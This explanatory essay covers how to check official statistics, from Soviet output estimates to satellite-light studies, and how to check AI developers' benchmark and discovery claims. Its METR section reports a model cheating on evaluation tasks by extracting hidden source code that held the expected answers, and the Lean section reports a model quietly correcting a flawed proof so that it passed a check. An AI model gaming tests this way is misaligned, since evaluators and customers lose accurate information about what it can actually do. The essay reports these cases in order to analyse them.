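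One weakness was that new products had no 1926/27 price, which allowed what economists call hidden inflation. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 lamps a year at 10 roubles each, then replaces them with 1,000 slightly different lamps at 12 roubles. If statisticians accept the new price as the "unchanged" one, output appears to rise by 20%, although the factory makes no more lamps than before.

The economist Alexander Gerschenkron identified another reason for high growth figures, one that required no cheating. Suppose a country produces only grain and tractors. In the early year, a ton of grain costs 1 rouble and a tractor costs 10. By the late year, the country has learned to make tractors for 2 roubles, while a ton of grain still costs 1.

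| | Tons of grain | Tractors | Total value at early prices | Total value at late prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 100 | 10 | 200 | 120 |
| Late year | 120 | 100 | 1,120 | 320 |
| Late year as a multiple of early year | 1.2 | 10 | 5.6 | 2.7 |

The economy grew 5.6-fold measured at early prices and 2.7-fold at late ones, and both figures are arithmetically correct. Early prices give the higher figure because the goods that become cheaper during industrialisation are usually the ones whose output grows fastest. Anyone comparing two growth figures therefore needs to know which year's prices each one uses.

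### Rebuilding the total

The American economist Abram Bergson and his colleagues developed a way to use Soviet quantities without trusting Soviet totals, and the CIA adopted it in the 1950s. Analysts collected output figures from Soviet handbooks, journals and newspapers. They then adjusted Soviet prices to reflect what goods cost to produce, by subtracting sales taxes and adding subsidies. They used the resulting values to weight industry, agriculture and other sectors when combining their growth rates.

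Using this method, the CIA estimated that industrial growth had slowed from 8.6% a year in 1956–59 to 6.7% in 1960–63. The official rates were about two percentage points higher. The CIA also estimated that the whole economy had grown by only 2.5% in 1963. President Johnson sent a delegation to explain these estimates to West European governments, and the CIA held a press conference. Noren, who worked on the estimates at the CIA, recalls that the press seemed more interested in the agency's motives than in the slowdown.

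In 1987 the journalist Vasily Selyunin and the economist Grigorii Khanin estimated in the Soviet magazine *Novy Mir* that the country's national income had grown six- or sevenfold between 1928 and 1985. The official figure was almost 90-fold. Western estimates came to about tenfold, according to Ofer's *Soviet Economic Growth*.

The table shows average annual growth in per cent. The figures for 1950 onwards come from Harrison, including those Khanin published in 1988.

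| Period | Official | CIA | Khanin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–85 | About 8.2 | 4.2 (Western estimates surveyed by Ofer) | 3.2–3.5 (with Selyunin) |
| 1950–60 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| 1960–65 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1965–70 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 1970–75 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1975–80 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 1980–85 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The columns are not perfectly comparable, because the official figures and Khanin's leave out many services that the CIA counted. All three show a long slowdown, so someone with only the official figures could have seen it.

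Khanin and the CIA both estimated that the Soviet economy grew by an average of 3.8% a year over 1950–87, but they disagreed about when the growth happened. Between 1980 and 1985 the economy grew by 19% in total according to the official rates, 9% according to the CIA and 3% according to Khanin. Khanin's figure suggests that the economy had almost stopped growing, rather than just being sluggish as the CIA's figure suggests.

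### Was the CIA still too generous?

According to Trachtenberg, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wanted to abolish the CIA partly because he believed it had hugely overestimated the size and growth of the Soviet economy. Other critics said the CIA relied too heavily on flawed Soviet data and counted goods without allowing for whether people wanted them, how long they had to queue for them or how soon the goods broke.

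Harrison defends the CIA's estimates of Soviet growth. Khanin, one of the strongest critics of Soviet statistics, calculated his own growth rates and got the same long-run average as the CIA. The CIA had also been reporting the slowdown since the early 1960s.

The estimates of size are harder to defend. For 1989 the CIA put Soviet output per person at 57% of the American level when it valued both countries' output at dollar prices, and 34% at rouble prices. Gerschenkron's effect helps explain the difference. Each country tends to make a lot of what is cheap at home, so its output looks larger when valued at the other country's prices. The economist Angus Maddison later put the 1989 figure at 32%, close to the CIA's rouble estimate, though his was at the low end of Western estimates. Readers who remembered only the dollar estimate would have thought the Soviet Union much richer than it was.

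Harrison also thinks some critics went too far. Around 1990, people began to believe estimates because they were low, regardless of the quality of the research. One Russian economist put Soviet output per person at 12% of the American level. Economists who compete to be sceptical will eventually produce figures as unreliable as the official ones.

### The same state's defence budget

The Soviet government wanted its economy to look large but its defence budget to look small. It reported defence spending of 17.1 billion roubles for 1980, less than 3% of national output. According to the Hoover Institution, this was less than people spent on sugar and sweets in state shops. Western estimates for the same year ranged from 48.7 billion to 107 billion roubles.

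Former officials said the Soviet Union understated its military budget to influence arms talks. Soviet leaders kept proposing that both sides cut their military budgets, and they reported cuts to make the offers more convincing. Stalin's government had also understated its spending during disarmament talks in the early 1930s, publishing only about a third of what it spent on defence in 1933. The talks had failed by 1935, and in 1936 the government went back to publishing truthful totals.

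The CIA estimated Soviet defence spending in much the same way as national output, by working out what the armed forces had and multiplying by estimated costs. In May 1976 it raised its estimate for 1970 from 29 billion roubles to 40–50 billion, which raised defence's estimated share of national output from under 8% to 11–13%. About 90% of the increase came from better information about prices and costs, so the revision mainly showed that the forces the CIA already knew about were a heavier burden on the economy, rather than that they were larger.

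Noren reports that the change caused consternation in Washington and damaged confidence in the CIA's figures, even though the agency's information about the weapons themselves was improving. The CIA then made a different mistake by continuing to report, until 1983, that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4–5% a year. That year it accepted that spending on new weapons had been flat since 1976. Senior officials at the CIA and the Defense Department resisted this correction, which came during President Reagan's military build-up.

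By 1986 the official military budget embarrassed Mikhail Gorbachev, who was trying to convince the West that the Soviet Union was not a threat. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, feared that publishing the real figure would make things worse, because Soviet weapons and conscripts were so cheap that it might be too low for anyone to believe. Oleg Beliakov, a senior party official, suggested an "artificial" figure instead. It would include the 20 billion roubles already published, and as a share of national output it would be "not worse" than Western countries' spending.

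The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported an official admission that the declared Soviet defence budget of 20.2 billion roubles did not include buying weapons. In May 1989 Gorbachev announced a new figure of 77.3 billion, nearly four times as high. That was about 9% of national output, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Puts Military Budget at $119 Billion* (1989). Two months before the announcement, the defence minister was still saying 3%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. American intelligence agencies estimated 15–17%, and the Committee on the Present Danger, an American pressure group, estimated 23–25%.

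The new figure met both of Beliakov's conditions, which is a reason for suspicion, but it may also have been an honest attempt at the true total. After decades of secrecy and artificial prices, Soviet leaders may no longer have known what that total was. Akhromeev told journalists that "for the first time, we know ourselves what we are spending", but CIA analysts suspected that the government still did not know how heavily it was subsidising its arms factories. They thought the true total could be 130–160 billion roubles.

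### Nove's law of equal cheating

False statistics can still give the right growth rate if they are distorted by the same proportion every year. Alec Nove argued that Western analysts could at least assume this of Soviet statistics, an assumption that became known as the "law of equal cheating".

Suppose true output rises from 100 to 103, which is growth of 3%. If officials exaggerate by 20% in both years, they report 120 and then 123.6, which is also growth of 3%. But if they exaggerate by 20% in the first year and 25% in the second, they report 120 and then 128.75. Growth now appears to be 7.3%:

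(1.03 × 1.25) / 1.20 − 1 ≈ 7.3%

If the exaggeration then stays at 25%, the reported growth rate goes back to 3%. To report 7.3% every year, a government would have to keep increasing the exaggeration, to about 80% after ten years. By then the reported output would be hard to reconcile with what visitors could see.

The law did not hold for official Soviet national income. Official growth was higher than the CIA's estimate in every period in the table, and differences in what the two measures covered are unlikely to explain the whole gap. It is safer to assume the law holds for physical output, where planners and customers limited how far padding could grow.

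A correction can also fail suddenly. The Los Angeles Times' *Cooking the Soviet Books* (1987) reported that Western experts had generally found Soviet statistics basically accurate, but had recently spotted outright deception. Officially, retail trade grew 4.3% in 1985 and 6.4% in 1986, but several experts who checked these figures against other data got about 1.6% and 0.5%. They also thought national income had grown 0.8% a year, not the official rate of more than 3%. Gorbachev was cutting alcohol production at the time, so officials may have had more bad news to hide than usual. But the CIA later estimated growth of 2.7% a year for 1985–87, so the experts' 0.8% may have been too low.

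Economic reform can change the motive for misreporting. The Jamestown Foundation notes that Soviet managers over-reported output to earn bonuses, while many Russian firms after the reforms under-reported it to avoid tax. Others still over-reported to get loans or subsidies. An analyst who kept applying the Soviet-era downward correction would have made many post-reform figures less accurate. Before relying on a trend, it is worth checking whether the rewards for reporting, or the definition of what was counted, changed during the period.

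### Comparing growth with lights at night

Economists can now check a country's growth without using its own data, because satellites can measure light at night and richer places generally use more of it. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared changes in light with the growth governments reported.

The study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and used ratings of political freedom from Freedom House, an American organisation. Martinez estimated how much reported output rises with light in democracies, then checked whether it rises more in autocracies for the same increase in light. As an invented example, suppose a 10% increase in light usually goes with 3% more reported output in a democracy and 4% more in an autocracy. If nothing else explains the difference, the autocracy is overstating its growth by a third.

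His main estimate was about 35%. A Becker Friedman Institute summary with the same title gives the example of an autocracy that grows by 2% and reports 2.7%. Over 20 years, that difference would make its economy look about 15% larger than it was. The exaggeration increases every year, which is the opposite of Nove's law.

An earlier draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) found that the gap was not explained by the quality of national statistics, or by ways autocracies may differ from democracies that could affect lighting, such as having more heavy industry, fewer cities or a weaker electricity network. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate, such as before elections and in years of low growth, a pattern that poor electricity networks would not obviously produce.

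Another clue is that the extra growth appears mostly in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders can't easily verify. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez says that autocracies avoid inflating their trade figures, which their trading partners can check.

This is good evidence that autocracies exaggerate on average, but it doesn't justify dividing every autocracy's growth rate by 1.35. Some may report honestly and others may exaggerate much more, so an analyst studying one country needs evidence from that country. Light is also a poor measure of some kinds of growth. A software company can double its sales without using more light, and the satellites used in the study could not register further increases in the brightest city centres.

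### China's national accounts

In China, some of the pressure to exaggerate comes from local officials, who supply much of the data and have had better career prospects if their area meets its growth target. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later prime minister, smiled as he told an American diplomat that such figures were "for reference only". He preferred indicators such as electricity use.

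China's national statistical office knows that local officials exaggerate their figures, and adjusts them downwards. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Chang-Tai Hsieh, Zheng Song and two colleagues checked these adjustments against tax records and other data that local officials would find harder to manipulate. They concluded that the adjustments were about right until 2008. Local exaggeration then increased, but the national office did not increase its correction to match, so official growth was about 1.7 percentage points a year too high between 2008 and 2016.

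If they are right, the statistical office's mistake was to rely on something like Nove's law after it had stopped being true, which could have happened without anyone in Beijing inventing a number. But the result depends on how closely tax receipts follow production, and tax collection can improve or worsen even when production doesn't change.

### Official figures about AI

The same approach can be applied to official AI statistics, by asking whether each one corresponds to something that outsiders can observe independently.

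| Official figure | Independent counterpart | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | Chip sales, export records, power supplies and satellite photographs of data centres | How fast the chips run in practice and what they are used for |
| Industrial robots | Manufacturers' sales | Whether AI controls them |
| AI patents | The patents, which anyone can count and read | Whether the inventions work or anyone uses them |
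| AI adoption | Only partial checks, such as surveys and records of model use | What counts as adoption and how much work the AI does |

Computing capacity is the easiest claim to check against physical evidence, because chips use electricity. Running 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips takes roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site with a 50-megawatt supply can't be running that many. The check also works when a government understates its capacity, for example to hide smuggled chips, which use power even though they don't appear in export records.

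A figure for computing capacity can mislead even when the chip count behind it is correct. Governments often give capacity in exaflops, and one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. But chips calculate faster when they use less precise numbers. By Nvidia's ratings, 10,000 H100s provide about 0.7 exaflops at 32-bit precision, 10 at 16-bit and 20 at 8-bit. A country could therefore report a huge increase without installing any new chips, by reporting its capacity at a lower precision. Analysts should convert the total back into numbers of chips wherever they can, much as Bergson went back to tons of steel.

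Patent counts are easy to compile but are a poor measure of capability. Chinese local governments long subsidised patent applications, which rewarded quantity, as Soviet output targets did. A better measure is the number of patents that owners also file abroad or keep paying to renew, because owners are less likely to spend their own money on a worthless patent.

Adoption figures are the hardest to check. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Minval, a news site summarising an article in Foreign Policy, notes that it isn't clear what this means. Suppose 300 out of 1,000 factories use AI every day and another 400 have tried it once. Adoption is 30% or 70%, depending on the definition, and local officials with a target to meet will prefer the broader one.

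The same article reports that China installed 354,000 industrial robots in a year, more than every other country combined, and made 12,800 humanoid robots. These numbers come from an industry federation and a German research institute, and they count physical machines. They are good evidence that Chinese factories are automating quickly, but not that China is near its 70% target, because an industrial robot can repeat a fixed set of movements for years without using AI.

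## Checking a developer's reported results

A developer's test scores are easier to check than a government's figure for AI adoption, because anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. But a lower score from an outsider doesn't necessarily mean the developer exaggerated, since two honest testers can get very different scores from the same model. A listener should first find out whether both ran the test the same way.

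### Six things to compare

1. The model. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had come second on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public came 32nd.
2. The questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified, but it left out 23 of the 500 programming problems because they didn't run reliably on its systems. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score would have been about 71.5%.
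3. The harness, since better tools or memory can raise a score without any change to the model.
4. The budget. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.
5. The scoring. The programmer Simon Willison noted that GPT-6 Astra's 99.2% on a test of taking software apart counted success within four attempts. If every problem were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded only 70% of the time would get the same score, because 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99.2%.
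6. The attempts that the developer did not report. Outsiders usually can't see these, so they have to ask.

The model comes first because the other comparisons mean little if the testers used different ones.

### Developers' scores beside outsiders' scores

The table compares scores for models released in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and tests models on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI tests. The SWE-bench team tests models with a deliberately simple harness. Live-SWE-agent is a more elaborate harness built by university researchers.

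| Model and test | Developer's score | Outside score | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% (Epoch AI) | OpenAI tested an earlier version with a large computing budget, and the problem sets differed |
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% | 65.0% (SWE-bench team) | Harness, reasoning effort and the 23 missing problems |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 70.6% (SWE-bench team) | Harness |
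| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 74.2% (SWE-bench team), 77.4% (Live-SWE-agent) | Harness |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPQA Diamond | 84% | 84% (Epoch AI) | None that matters |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 98% | 97.6% (Epoch AI) | Rounding |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 99.9% or 62.7% (ARC Prize) | Harness |

Some of the outside scores match the developer's, and one of the two for Gemini 3 Pro is higher. The largest gap, for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, comes mainly from the harness. For the next two largest gaps, for o3 and GPT-5, several conditions differed at once. On SWE-bench Verified, the simple harness gave scores 2 to 10 points below the developers', and the harness may account for some or all of that difference.

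Nobody appears to have systematically measured the typical inflation in reported results. That would mean choosing a representative sample of models and tests in advance, then repeating each developer's test under the conditions it described. These seven comparisons can't substitute for that, because they are well-known cases with public figures, and people are more likely to publicise a large gap than a match. They do show that there is no standard number of points to subtract.

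A match between the developer's score and an outside tester's doesn't prove that the test is good. If the model saw the questions during training, both testers will get the same inflated score. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, which is a reason to give more weight to results on the problems Epoch withheld.

### Harness: 62.7% or 99.9%

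ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two main scores. Astra got 62.7% with the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It got 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

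Those two scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and at "high" they were 54.8% and 99.9%. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features, so the harness mattered much more than the reasoning setting on this test.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra's release. In July 2026 it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, about its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, the standard harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, and Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI argued that any test measures the set-up as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for every company to keep comparisons fair.

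Both positions are reasonable. A customer who will use OpenAI's memory features wants to know how well Astra works with them, while someone comparing Astra with a rival's model needs both models tested in the same harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

The press made the misleading comparison. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. This made Astra's score look nearly 13 times as high as Sol's. On the standard harness, it was eight times as high, which is still a large improvement.

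### Scoring: 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a programming task by how long it takes skilled people. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) got three very different estimates from the same runs, depending on how it treated the cheating:

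| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The estimates differ so much because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model tries a long task ten times. It succeeds without cheating three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts can therefore put the task above, at or below the model's time horizon. Dropping the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

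None of the rules measures what Sol would have done without cheating. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. But a customer who needs working software gains nothing from a program that passes the test only by cheating, so 270 hours would be a poor guide to the model's usefulness. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, based partly on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI.

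METR's conclusion was also not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post because METR had used confidential information. METR says the review was meant to protect secrets and did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on that information. An outside test is more persuasive when the tester can publish unfavorable results without the developer's approval.

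### Selection: the best of 27

A developer can improve its leaderboard ranking by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

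Suppose all 27 versions were equally good. Their scores would still differ by luck, because different people would vote on different answers. If the luck follows a bell curve, each version has a 97.5% chance of scoring less than 1.95 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all 27 do so is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%, so the best score will typically be about two standard deviations above the average.

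If the noise has a standard deviation of ten Arena points, the winning version will look about 20 points better than it is. Scoring that version only on a fresh round of votes would remove this overstatement, on average, while adding the new votes to the old ones would only reduce it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a much larger effect: in its simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. If the versions were equally good, the noise would have to be about 65 points to produce that gain, much more than is usual for Arena scores. Most of the simulated gain therefore probably comes from some versions being better than others. Chatbot Arena's operators made a similar objection, arguing that picking the best performer is not unfair if it really is the best. That defence works when the developer releases the version it picked, but the Llama 4 Maverick that people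 could download was not the version that ranked second on the leaderboard.

The researchers also entered several versions of their own models in the real Arena, and found that doing this could give a company an advantage even when the versions were identical. A listener should therefore ask how many versions a developer tried, as well as whether the published score is correct.

### A measure that only the developer can calculate

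Outsiders can't repeat some measurements. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The figure depends on what counts as leading, how Anthropic divides its work into pieces, and who rates each piece. Anthropic disclosed that its own models did the rating.

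Another measure gives a very different impression. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Both figures may be accurate, because a model can write most of the code for a project that a person leads.

Neither figure shows how much faster the research is going. If the 26% of work that Claude led had taken no time and the rest had taken as long as before, the research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1/(1 − 0.26)). The true effect could be smaller, because people have to check Claude's work, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. In June Anthropic also reported that the length of task AI systems could complete was doubling roughly every four months. That finding is about models improving faster, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement Claude caused.

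The rise from under 1% to 26% is more informative than either number alone if Anthropic kept the definition and the ratings consistent. A constant bias would barely affect the trend, as with Nove's law of equal cheating, but a newer model that gave Claude's contribution higher ratings for the same work would exaggerate the rise. Anthropic could test for this by asking outside researchers to rate a random sample of the work from both months without telling them which month each piece came from.

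### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Claims of discovery are harder to judge than test scores because a correct result may not be new, and the model may not have done most of the work. Two announcements in September 2026 led to disputes about these points.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for an answer. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved that a smooth flow can do this when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

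Strong evidence supports the result. OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software rejects any step that doesn't follow. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone has to check that this statement matches the original problem. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) found no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had both checked the statement and audited the code. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from the 166-page written version.

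In October, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the written proof and the Lean proof don't match. At one point, the written proof controls a function using four extra derivatives (repeated rates of change), while the Lean proof needs five. The Lean code therefore proves a weaker bound there, and the stronger bound in the written proof remains unchecked.

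They also showed how a flawed proof can appear to pass a formal check. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The statement is true, but the proof wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked Astra to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and the code passed.

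Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the main result would still stand, but readers of the paper could not assume that Lean had checked every step. The Clay Institute's procedure is slower. TVP World reports that the institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance before it will consider awarding the prize, which OpenAI says it does not intend to claim.

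The result seems to have been new, but parts of the approach came from earlier work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI solved the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it, although many experts had imagined a version without an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said the mathematicians Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba deserved credit for the key ideas behind the forcing method. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already used a force to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity, and OpenAI acknowledges that they did so first.

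On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported shortly afterwards that nobody outside their team had checked it. The proof also relies on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

OpenAI's own account shows that people directed the model's search. Its researchers chose the problem, gave different versions to different groups of AI agents, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes when it looked promising. They also used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and took 88 hours. OpenAI says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own findings, so the model may well have supplied the mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026)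 describes the paper as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

It is also unclear whether the model learned from its rivals, Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had used Codex for their own work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their sessions and got no answer, though he said he was not accusing anyone. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It says de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

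OpenAI points out that the proofs differ significantly and that its solution to the fluid problem without viscosity uses no outside force. These differences are some evidence against copying, but OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a force, as Alpöge and Buckmaster's earlier work did. Settling the matter would require access to OpenAI's training records.

OpenAI handled a later claim more carefully. In October it said that a model had solved part of another Clay problem, about the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked the Lean code against the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied it matched. They published the code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they did not claim to understand fully.

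### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic's claim about the enzyme system in viruses, which it named ART, is less certain because no equivalent of Lean can confirm what a piece of DNA does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that ART's function was unknown and that other scientists had not reviewed the results. Early experiments suggested that it might be programmable, like the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Amodei called the finding "preliminary" but told the UN Security Council that it might be a new gene-editing mechanism. Two weeks later, Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) still described the function as unknown.

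Mestre, the Copenhagen researcher who disputes the discovery, thinks the comparison with CRISPR is wrong. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says the molecules are retrons, which make DNA from an RNA template. He agrees they might be useful for gene editing, so this part of the dispute is about how the system works, which experiments should be able to settle.

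Anthropic and Mestre can both be partly right about whether the discovery was new. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that scientists already knew the central enzyme. Anthropic claimed that Claude was the first to recognise the repeated DNA beside it and an additional protein. Mestre says his Copenhagen group's unpublished work dates from 2022, so the discovery could be new to the scientific literature but already known to his group. Amodei also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

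The least settled question is how much Claude did alone. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system. Anthropic says its scientists wrote the initial instructions and ran the laboratory experiments, while the agents narrowed more than 200,000 genes to 20 worth examining. If that is accurate, Claude did most of the search but could not have tested the result without people. Mestre still suspects that people steered the search, perhaps by giving Claude prepared data on sequences they already knew. He has offered no proof of this, and says he has no proof that Claude used his unpublished work.

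The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, relaying a New York Times report, says Anthropic has since replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. The company also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre says Claude could also read his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators, so to answer fully, Anthropic would have to say whether its denial covers those too.

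## Reading a developer's warning about its own model

People usually find a damaging admission more credible than a boast, because few speakers would invent something that hurts them. If a carmaker says its brakes fail, nobody suspects it of trying to sell more cars. But a developer that calls its AI model dangerous may benefit as well as face regulation, because it is also telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. A model that can break into banks, for example, must be very good at programming, which many customers want to buy.

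How much a developer benefits from warning about its model depends on the danger. A warning that the model can find flaws in any web browser describes a strength, though one that the wrong people might use. A developer comes closer to a true admission against interest when it warns that its model doesn't stay within its instructions, because that is a defect, like bad brakes. Many warnings describe both strengths and defects, so a listener should separate them.

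### From GPT-2 to "criti-hype"

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version in case people used it to produce convincing fakes. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times) that the release only made people more curious about OpenAI's work. This suggests that withholding a model attracts attention, but it doesn't prove OpenAI was bluffing, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm never comes.

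Critics now call this kind of warning "criti-hype". The term comes from an essay by Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech and discussed it on the Vice podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Vinsel's main targets were critics who accept a company's inflated claims and repeat them as dangers. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, applies the term to companies that exaggerate their own faults to promote their technology.

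Such criticism grew in 2026. *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick* (2026), an opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that calling programs "agents" that send "messages" makes them sound more capable than they are, which suits an industry that has attracted a trillion dollars of investment. In SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), the AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras thinks the warnings involve marketing and an attempt to avoid responsibility.

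However, some of the critics accept part of what the companies say. Senén Barro, who spoke at the same briefing as López de Mántaras, saw no basis for claiming that humanity was close to an existential risk, but he considered AI's cybersecurity risks a real concern. Jones also takes the risk of AI attacks on infrastructure seriously. Their objections work best against vague predictions of extinction, which are harder to check than a claim that a particular model can break into computers.

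### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos

Anthropic made such a claim on 7 April 2026, when its *Project Glasswing* announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said that the model had found nearly all of them without human steering, and that AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws.

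Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave the technical evidence. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. It also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

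The technical post by Carlini and colleagues was more cautious than the announcement. One of the announcement's three examples was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, but they said it was not critical and would be hard to exploit. They also couldn't be certain that the thousands of other flaws were as serious as the model had rated them. Contractors had checked 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89%. That is a good result, but Anthropic sent its contractors the most severe findings, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

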